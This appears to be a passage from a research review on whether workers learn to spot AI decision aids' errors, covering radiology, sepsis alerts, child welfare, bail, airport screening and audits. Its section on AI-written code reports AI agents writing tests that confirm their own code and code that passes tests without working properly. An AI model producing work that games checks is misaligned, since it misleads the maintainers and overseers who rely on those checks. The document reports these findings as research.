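This is good evidence that the screening as a whole improved. If radiologists had followed every extra alarm, the share of healthy women they cleared would probably have fallen. But screening may have improved without anyone learning the AI's weaknesses. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could have benefited from accurate marks even if they accepted correct and incorrect ones equally often. To test whether radiologists knew when the AI was wrong, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists rejected its false alarms with how often they rejected its correct ones.

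### Emergency scans for lung clots

The longest record of radiologists adjusting to an AI comes from emergency and hospital scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at an American hospital system. About half were taken before the hospital system introduced an AI between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

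In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the scans the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the fall could reflect learning from patients' outcomes or automation bias, a growing tendency to defer to the machine. Hospitals may also encourage staff to accept alerts to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

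Suppose 85 of 100 alerts are correct and 15 are false. A radiologist who rejects 12 alerts, all of them false, has learned a great deal about the AI. One who rejects 12 at random dismisses about 10 real clots and 2 false alarms. Both reject 12% of alerts, so the rejection rate can't show which of them has learned.

The fall may not reflect changes in individual radiologists. They appeared in the AI-period data for an average of only 1.7 years, and five of the eight sites began using the AI later than the rest, so some of the drop could come from new people reading the scans. Radiologists also still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting about half of the AI's alerts and others accepting nearly all of them. If they had all learned the same AI's accuracy from outcomes, their rejection rates should have converged, though chance can produce extreme rates among radiologists who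 read few scans.

Repeat scans can rarely help check who was right, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. The published percentages fit a group of 26 rescanned patients whose first AI alert had been rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 8 of them had a clot and 17 did not. In those 8, the AI may have been right the first time, or a clot may have formed later.

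Treatment makes repeat scans even harder to interpret, because doctors give blood-thinning drugs to patients with a clot. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, the second scan was clear in 54% of cases, but the clot could have gone by then, so the first diagnosis was not necessarily wrong.

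Radiologists say that they learn an AI's weaknesses. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with users of AI for chest X-rays. One with seven years' experience said, "As we use it more, we learn where it often gets things wrong". They described checking those findings more carefully and moving faster through the rest. Such learning is plausible for errors that a radiologist can recognise on the image, such as a rib that the AI has mistaken for a lump. For subtler errors, radiologists may be counting the AI's disagreements with them as errors. Nobody compared what the radiologists believed they had learned with the AI's actual errors.

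### Sepsis alerts and the effect of treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes one such system in emergency departments. Nurses received the alerts and passed about 55% of them on to doctors. The patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time.

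If a patient recovers after an alert and antibiotics, staff can't tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with alerts would get worse without treatment, and that prompt antibiotics prevent this in 30 of those 40. Staff see 10 patients get worse, so the alert may seem right 10% of the time when the true figure is 40%, and a more effective treatment would make it seem even less accurate.

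In breast screening, accepting an alert can lead to a biopsy that shows whether the patient has cancer. With sepsis, treating a patient after an alert can prevent the deterioration that would have shown the alert was correct. Staff could better test whether the alerts are accurate by ignoring some of them, but this would harm patients.

Hospitals can't assume that the alerts are good, either. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The same review also cites results for a different system, TREWS, where the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours.

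But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the TREWS study at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or when more staff are on shift, and both affect survival. The study therefore can't establish how many lives the alerts saved. It also can't show whether staff responded to the right alerts, because a patient who survives after a quick response might have survived anyway.

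### When the correct answer is another doctor's opinion

For some diagnoses, no biopsy or later illness shows whether the diagnosis was correct. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, most of them practising radiologists, tested five AI tools. The developers reported high accuracy for all five. The hospital then ran its own trials with its own answer keys.

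| AI tool | Developers' answer key | Hospital's answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | Outlines by one senior specialist |
| Estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three specialists' estimates | Average of two specialists' estimates |
| Prioritising chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
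| Finding cancer on mammograms | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. When the managers looked into why, they began to doubt the answer keys as well as the tools. Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and one manager told Lebovitz and colleagues, "There's no gold standard". The radiologists who labelled the mammograms had not seen the women's earlier images, which the hospital considered essential in ordinary practice. Another manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out that a tool has missed a breast cancer.

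An answer key can also reflect a hospital's preferences. For the chest X-ray tool, managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many cases the tool moved up the queue. After the change, an AI that flagged an enlarged heart would have been marked wrong for an answer the old key counted as right.

Feedback based on expert labels therefore teaches people to predict what those experts would say. This can help a trainee, but it can't reveal a mistake the experts share. If developers also trained the AI on labels from similar experts, the AI may have learned the same mistake, and the feedback will mark it as correct.

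Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists' readings of the same chest X-ray vary widely. In one of the best-known experiments with practising radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had them assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without information about the patient's medical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which re-uses the data, reports that 227 radiologists assessed X-rays from 324 patients. In one of the experiment's three versions, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations.

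On average, the radiologists were more accurate when they had the medical history, but not when they had the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so agreement with the AI could make them too confident.

Seeing the true diagnoses could teach radiologists how often they and the AI make the same mistake. The abstract does not mention feedback, so the result is not evidence that radiologists fail to learn from it. Even with feedback after every case, a radiologist in the 60-case version would have had only 30 cases with AI predictions to learn from. The first-year rejection rate of nearly 30% that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reported might reflect a similar reluctance to use AI, but their radiologists had years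 to change their habits.

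## Courts, child welfare and lending: decisions that hide the outcome

Most cancers that a radiologist misses are eventually found. But if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come to court. Child welfare agencies and lenders face the same problem, known as selective labels, and in some of their cases the missing outcome will never be known.

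### What each decision reveals

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail and lending in these terms, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare.

| | Bail | Child welfare hotline | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI predicts | Missed court dates or re-arrest before trial | Placement in foster care, often within two years | Default |
| Decision that reveals the outcome | Release | Investigation | Granting the loan |
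| Decision that hides it | Detention | No investigation | Refusal |
| Usual wait | Until the trial | Weeks for an investigator's findings, up to two years for a placement | Months or years |
| Who finds out first | The court or the police | The investigator | The lender's accounts staff |

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The screeners don't visit the families and may never learn what an investigation found. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that the caseworkers who do visit don't see the score, so they can't compare it with what they find.

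A foster placement is also a decision by the agency, so it is an imperfect measure of whether a child was in danger. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". A high score that leads to an investigation can therefore make the removal it predicts more likely.

If the agency doesn't investigate, someone may call again about the same child. But a second call is weak evidence of harm, since parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly.

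### Which mistakes people see

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants and detaining 30, and a judge always follows it. Of the 70 released, 14 miss court or commit an offence, while 18 of the 30 detained would have done neither if released. The tool has made 32 mistakes, but the judge can see only the 14 mistaken releases, so none of its recommendations to detain look wrong.

The judge might respond by detaining 10 more of the people the tool would release. If the judge picks them at random, on average 2 would have failed and 8 would not. Visible mistakes then fall from 14 to 12, but total mistakes rise from 32 to 38. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the judge's decisions have become worse.

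Lenders see the same kind of mistake as judges. Loan officers find out whether they were right to go against the tool's advice only when they make the loan.

At a child welfare hotline, screeners usually learn the outcome only if they choose the more intrusive option, an investigation, so the mistakes they see are mostly false alarms. They may hear about an investigation that found nothing, but not about a child who suffered after they decided against one. This could push them towards overriding high risk scores. A child's death could push them the other way, because it is much more likely to become known.

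Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, says it wants the tool to miss fewer risks to children and to reduce intrusive investigations of low-risk families. Its staff can judge the second aim more easily than the first. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers sometimes complained about investigations they thought unnecessary, but caseworkers who never visit a family can't point out that it should have been investigated.

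### When the hotline's scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool gave researchers a rare chance to see what screeners do with wrong scores. The tool estimated each child's risk of foster placement and of another call to the hotline, and displayed the highest result on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool showed a flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it missed parts of some families' histories.

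De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Their sample of 11,802 calls excluded those the county was legally required to investigate. Screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, compared with 58% of similar cases before the county adopted the tool.

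Screeners did not rely on the displayed score alone. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that deserved a flag about as often when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

The display did not show when a score was wrong, but screeners could still read the original records and had heard the caller. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would do as well.

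Outcomes were available only for the families the county investigated. Among those with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. This suggests screeners were right to investigate the underrated families. For families the county did not investigate, the researchers could compare decisions only with the tool's corrected score. If that score was low but the child was in danger, a decision not to investigate would still have looked correct.

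In a later version, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), re-analysed the fault with 23,626 calls from before and after the launch. They found that the errors were not random. A false zero matters only if a family has something in its records, so the underrated families may have been at higher risk than others with the same correct score. After adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation and other factors, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. Screeners may have noticed dangers that even the correct score missed.

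The re-analysis also found 41 cases in which the tool displayed a flag by mistake. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high in these cases as in similar ones without a flag, and the families were less likely to receive services afterwards. Because there were so few cases, the researchers treat this only as a hint that the flag led screeners to investigate too often.

The 2020 paper had interpreted screeners' responses to wrong flags more favourably, because they investigated 57% of the cases with a wrong flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Both interpretations could be correct, since screeners might reject wrong flags more often than correct ones but still investigate some families they would have left alone without a flag.

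### What screeners learn from using the tool

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of them knew little about how it worked. The county had deliberately told them little because it worried they might alter the inputs to get the score they wanted.

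The workers found their own ways to learn about the tool. Screeners guessed what a score would be before running it, sometimes as a group game. Others compared the results with and without a relative included in the calculation. They also discussed surprising scores with colleagues, although the official procedure assigned only one screener and one supervisor to each case.

Workers' guesses were often accurate, but some of their beliefs about the score were wrong or too simple. They thought that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor once saw a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs.

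These methods taught workers to predict the score, but a worker who knows that repeated calls raise the score still needs to find out whether children with many calls are in more danger. Workers judged this partly from what they knew about each family, but Kawakami and colleagues warn that the workers' idea of accuracy didn't always match the tool's. The tool predicted placement over two years, whereas workers cared mainly about whether a child was safe now.

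Workers mostly got feedback about how often they disagreed with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about overrides of the mandatory flag, and some workers said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgment to avoid overriding it too often. Workers could comment on scores they thought were wrong, but some said the replies only explained why the score was right.

Workers may also have underestimated the tool's influence. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a score that was high but not high enough to trigger the flag.

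### Judges who override the score

Judges also know things that a risk score leaves out, but their overrides have a much worse record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The data came from one American city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Judges there saw a risk score and a recommendation on whether to release each defendant.

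When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most of them were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods to deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants. These methods use naturally occurring differences between cases in place of random assignment. Simply comparing released and detained defendants would not work, because a judge may react to something that isn't in the records. If two defendants have the same record but the judge releases only the one with a supportive family in court, that defendant's good behaviour may be weak evidence of how the other would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* identifies judges' use of unrecorded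 information as a difficulty in testing whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions.

A lack of useful feedback may explain the poor overrides, but providing it might not improve them. Judges who knew every available outcome might still give too much weight to a defendant's manner in court. They may also have aims other than preventing misconduct, such as letting a parent stay with a child. A decision made for that reason could count as a mistake in the study even if the judge understood the risk.

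Public pressure can also change how judges use a tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. One possible reason is that voters may hear about a crime committed by someone a judge released, but never learn that a detained person would not have committed one.

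A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame for being lenient. Kentucky judges were already receiving risk predictions in June 2011, when the state began recommending against money bail for defendants below a certain risk level. Albright found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame if something went wrong.

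De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly too high.

### A field trial with outcomes for uninvestigated children

Researchers can sometimes find outcomes that the decision-makers don't see. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children over 17 months at a child welfare agency in Colorado. They used statewide hospital records to follow children whether or not the agency investigated. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of households they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal within two years.

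Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although this result alone could be due to chance. The agency did not carry out more investigations overall, so the improvement probably came from investigating different families.

The most direct test of those choices is what happened to the children whose families the agency did not investigate. Their later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Investigation could not explain the difference, so Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams had become better at recognising low-risk cases. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it wasn't.

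The teams did not achieve this by following the score more closely. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. The score summarised a family's past contact with the agency, while the workers also knew the current allegation, which the tool did not use. Workers mentioned family structure and changes over time more often in their notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from searching old records and let them concentrate on what was happening now. Almost all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

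The teams did not see children's medical histories when they made their decisions. The benefit didn't appear to depend on gradual learning. The estimated effect was similar for children who entered in each of the trial's first three quarters, but it disappeared for those who entered in the fourth, possibly because there was less time to observe their hospital visits. The estimates for each quarter are too uncertain to rule out some learning.

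Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than either workers or the algorithm would have done alone, which would be complementarity in a real workplace. The comparison with workers alone comes from the randomised trial, but the one with the algorithm relies on simulations, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself. Hospital records also miss abuse and neglect that never lead to a visit.

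### Private information as a substitute for feedback

The child welfare studies count against the claim that people need outcome feedback to catch an AI's mistakes. In Allegheny County, one family's score seemed high mainly because the tool had included the father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described a visit to the child by a worrying relative, which the tool had no information about. In both cases, workers had good reason to doubt the score before any outcome was known.

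Private information helps most when the tool has missing or wrong facts, and less when the facts are right but the tool gives them the wrong weight. Suppose a tool exaggerates the danger to children whose parents have used mental health services. A screener can confirm that a parent used those services without learning that the tool overrates the risk. To discover this, someone would have to compare scores with outcomes for many such families, including some high-scoring families that the agency didn't investigate.

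People also need to learn whether their private information is useful. A child welfare screener can check whether a father is in prison, and his imprisonment obviously affects whether he can harm a child at home. A judge's impression that a defendant seems sorry is harder to test. If the judge detains everyone who seems unrepentant, the judge never sees how they would have behaved if released and can't learn whether the impression predicts anything. People may therefore need feedback as much to learn which of their own clues to trust as to learn about the AI.

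Many laboratory experiments leave out information that workers have and the AI lacks. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the AI in such experiments often has all the relevant information that participants have, and sometimes more, which may give it an artificial advantage. Participants have little basis for overriding the AI if they see no correct answers and have no information that it lacks. A screener who has just spoken to a child's teacher has a better basis, so experiments without feedback may underestimate how well such workers can catch an AI's mistakes.

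## Ways to supply the missing answers at work

An employer whose staff rarely learn how their cases turned out can still provide some answers. It can plant cases with known answers, test staff on old cases, investigate a sample of current ones, run automatic checks, or give staff the answers during training. Most of the evidence is about whether people get better at the task, and much less is about whether they learn to recognize when an AI is wrong.

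### Planted cases at airport security

Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags, so airport screeners get almost no natural feedback on whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three feedback messages. Screeners see one after finding a planted image and another after failing to react in time. If they raise the alarm over a bag without a planted image, they see a third message stating that there was none, and staff then inspect the bag.

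Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The average screener saw 345 every six months, far more answers than participants get in a typical experiment. Screeners found a growing share of the images over the four years. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have started to recognise the images, since the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Every screener got feedback, so we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from it.

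The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener's odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their performance on planted images. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so someone who finds 90% of the planted images probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

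One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports no planted image in it.

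Planting images takes a modest amount of ongoing work. Screeners have to recheck each bag in which they found a planted image, and someone has to maintain a library of about 1,000 images for each type of machine.

The machines in this study did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners learned about their own performance, not an AI's. To teach staff about an AI, an employer would have to plant cases on which the AI gives wrong advice. If the AI misses one knife in ten but half of the planted knives are ones it missed, staff will see far too many failures and may stop trusting it.

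### Test sets for radiologists

Radiologists can practise on old mammograms whose answers are known. British breast screening readers must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which offers a set of 60 cases twice a year. According to *Radiologist Self-training*, a similar Australian set takes about two hours, and the radiologist then sees a summary of their performance. The organisers' main burden is finding suitable cases, because they need a biopsy result for each cancer and years of follow-up for each normal mammogram.

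Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, gave 25 Vietnamese radiologists a set of 60 cases that concentrated on a type of cancer often missed in Vietnam. The radiologists saw the answers after finishing the whole set, then read a second set of 60. The share of cancers they detected rose by 11.4%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell by 18.5%. This may be partly because they became more willing to call any mammogram suspicious. One measure of how well they separated cancers from normal cases got worse, while another, which also required them to mark the right place, improved. The second set was harder and the study had no group without feedback, so it is difficult to say how much the answers helped.

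British organisers tried the reverse, with a set designed to teach readers which features do not need further tests (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). Among the 317 readers who also took the regular sets before and after it, the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards, which is an improvement only if readers still find the cancers. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of cases affects whether readers become more or less cautious.

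There is some evidence that practice on test sets carries over to real screening. *Look how far we have come*, a review of the Australian programme, cites a study in which radiologists who improved on the test sets also tended to improve in audits of their clinical work. However, radiologists gaining experience would probably have improved on both anyway.

Test sets could also show readers where an AI fails. Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, describes a study in which an AI read the same 120 PERFORMS cases as 552 people. With such results, the organisers could show readers the AI's advice beside the correct answer. But errors are scarce, since the second set in Trieu and colleagues' study had 20 cancers and an AI that finds 90% of cancers would miss only about two. Organisers could add more cases that the AI got wrong, but they would then have to tell readers how rare such mistakes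 are in practice.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit gives staff the correct answers for some of their own current cases. Auditors choose cases at random and find the answers by a slower or more expensive method, such as a second investigation. The covert tests at the airport come close to this, but Buser and colleagues had only about 2.5 usable tests per screener over four years, too few for anyone to learn much from.

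How many cases an audit needs depends on what staff have to notice. Suppose a clerk relies on an AI that reads 90% of handwritten forms correctly, and an update reduces this to 70%. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- Auditors pick handwritten forms at random and always find the right answer.
- The AI's errors on different forms are independent.
- The clerk knows that the old accuracy was 90%.
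- The accuracy drops at the start of a month and stays at 70%.
- The clerk wants at least an 80% chance of noticing within that month, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month when nothing has changed.

The clerk counts the AI's errors each month and reports a problem if there are too many. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count.

| Handwritten forms audited per month | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the fall |
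|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 or more | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 4 or more | 1% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 76% |
| 25 | 6 or more | 3% | 81% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 94% |

The clerk therefore needs 25 audited forms a month. If handwritten forms make up a fifth of the work and auditors sample from all of it, they must check about 125 forms to get 25 handwritten ones. Sampling the handwritten forms separately takes less work.

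An employer that audits only 5 handwritten forms a month will need five months to audit 25. If the clerk accepts the AI's reading of 100 such forms a month, the lower accuracy will cause about 100 extra errors in that time, compared with 20 if the audits were finished in one month. The AI's accuracy is the same for everyone who uses it on similar forms, so ten clerks could pool their results, with each contributing two or three audited forms.

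The assumptions make the task look easier than it often is. If the clerk has to estimate the old accuracy from an earlier audit, each audit needs about 50 forms. If auditors get 10% of the answers wrong at random, the required number roughly doubles. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes more than three times as many forms as detecting a fall to 70%. A clerk who watches ten kinds of form, with 25 audited forms of each, has about a 29% chance each month of at least one false alarm.

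Audits also only work if someone can find the answer. A bank could make a few small loans to randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses as the cost of the audit. It would be hard to justify a court releasing defendants at random for the same purpose.

### Automatic tests of AI-written code

Programmers can get answers in minutes by running automatic tests, which feed set inputs to a program and check the results, though the tests cover only what the programmers who wrote them thought to check. These tests matter more now that AI agents write whole software changes and submit them as pull requests, proposals that a human maintainer can merge into the project or reject.

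*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the tests miss. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI, without being told who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some failed to solve the original problem.

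The maintainers' judgement is also imperfect. They approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR adjusted its estimate of the gap for this inconsistency. The AI agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The exact rejection rate may therefore not apply to current systems. Still, a reviewer who treated every passing test as proof of correct code would have overestimated these AIs.

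Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 programming tasks in a popular set were faulty. Some tests failed correct code because they required details that the instructions didn't mention. Others checked too little and could pass incomplete work. Human reviewers reported this second fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The audit was also labor-intensive, because five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

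Who writes the tests also matters. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests are worse at detecting faults than human-written ones. An AI that is trying to make its tests pass tends to write tests that confirm the code it has just produced. If it misunderstood the task, its tests may repeat the mistake, and the programmer will see a pass. An office record copied from the AI's answer has the same problem, because it will match the answer even if the answer is wrong.

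A second AI can review the code, but it may miss the same errors as the first. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook errors the researcher had planted in short programs. For errors that required knowledge of a particular business or field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the error and the model.

Programmers might also learn from what happens to an AI's pull requests, but merges and rejections are ambiguous. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged most of the pull requests from Claude Code, an AI programming tool, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. It also cites an inspection of 717 rejected pull requests from AI agents, 33% of which had no visible reason for rejection. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*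 (2026), failing tests explained 18.1% of unmerged fixes, and maintainers rejected another 4.9% after review and revision. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) lists duplicate submissions and abandonment by the reviewer as other common reasons. Counting every rejection as an AI error would therefore underrate the AI.

### Training with the answers before working without them

If an employer can't provide answers during the work, it can collect old cases and use them for training. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a training exercise designed to show people where an AI is weak. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice along with highlights of the words that had influenced it most, and then gave a final answer.

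Every participant judged three sets of reviews, of ten, eight and ten, and saw no answers for the first or last set. For the middle eight, 177 participants did a "debugging" exercise in which they corrected highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's advice was right. After each review, they learned whether the advice was right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without answers.

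The exercise did not improve reliance. These are the averages for the participants who did it.

| Measure | First ten reviews | Last ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

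The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. He and his colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. This fits the results for the group that saw the AI's wrong answers first, whose rate of switching to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. But the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging, so some of the decline may have come from tiredness. The average session took 51 minutes.

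The choice of training cases may explain why the exercise didn't help. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each test but on only four of the eight in training, so the training made it look less accurate than it was in the tests. He and colleagues also chose at random which advice would be wrong, so the errors probably had no pattern that participants could use later.

The participants also trusted the AI too little, while the exercise was best suited to correcting too much trust. Before training, the average participant thought the AI was right on about six of the first ten reviews, when it was right on eight. They would have scored 80% by following it every time. Learning about the AI's mistakes could help them on at most two of the last ten reviews, whereas they needed to accept more of its advice on the other eight. Employers could avoid this mismatch by first testing whether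 staff follow an AI too much or too little, and by using training cases in which it errs about as often as it does at work.

### Whether the learning lasts

The effects of feedback can last at least briefly after the feedback stops. In the re-arrest experiment, people who had seen outcomes in the first phase still relied on the AI less in the second. That experiment and the debugging exercise both tested people soon after training, but employers need to know what staff will do months later.

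*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) presents a mathematical model and simulations but no new data, and it has not yet gone through peer review. It models people who judge whether evidence supports a claim with the help of an AI's verdict, then read a correct explanation from another source. In the model, people remember a rule for months mainly if they checked the evidence themselves before reading the explanation, and they check less as they come to see the AI as more reliable. An AI that is always right could therefore leave people less able to judge claims without it than an AI that sometimes errs.

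In the model, people update their estimate of the AI's reliability with the same weighted average used to compare the speed-dating and re-arrest experiments. Suppose an employer tells staff that an AI is right 80% of the time, and they give this figure the weight of ten observed verdicts. After they see 30 correct verdicts, their estimate will be (8 + 30) ÷ 40, or 95%, and the employer's figure will carry only a quarter of the weight. If staff then stop learning the correct answers, their estimate will stay at 95% even if the AI gets worse.

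In earlier research that Trattner cites, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them, which favours training with real errors over a written warning. Trattner also cites mixed evidence on how long training lasts. Where researchers followed up lessons on spotting false claims, the benefits faded within weeks or months, but rules for judging claims about medical treatments, learned at school or from a podcast, still helped a year later. None of these studies measured how long people remember which mistakes a particular AI makes.

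An update can make even a lasting memory out of date, as in the game with Marvin. METR found that faults changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more of the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without working properly. The main change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better-written code, so a reviewer who had learned to treat untidy code as a sign of trouble would have needed a different sign.

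An employer can run a new version of the AI on planted cases and test sets before anyone uses it at work. Staff could then see which answers had changed and whether the new ones were right. This would take hours, while an audit takes a month or more, but it would reveal only the kinds of error that the old cases include.
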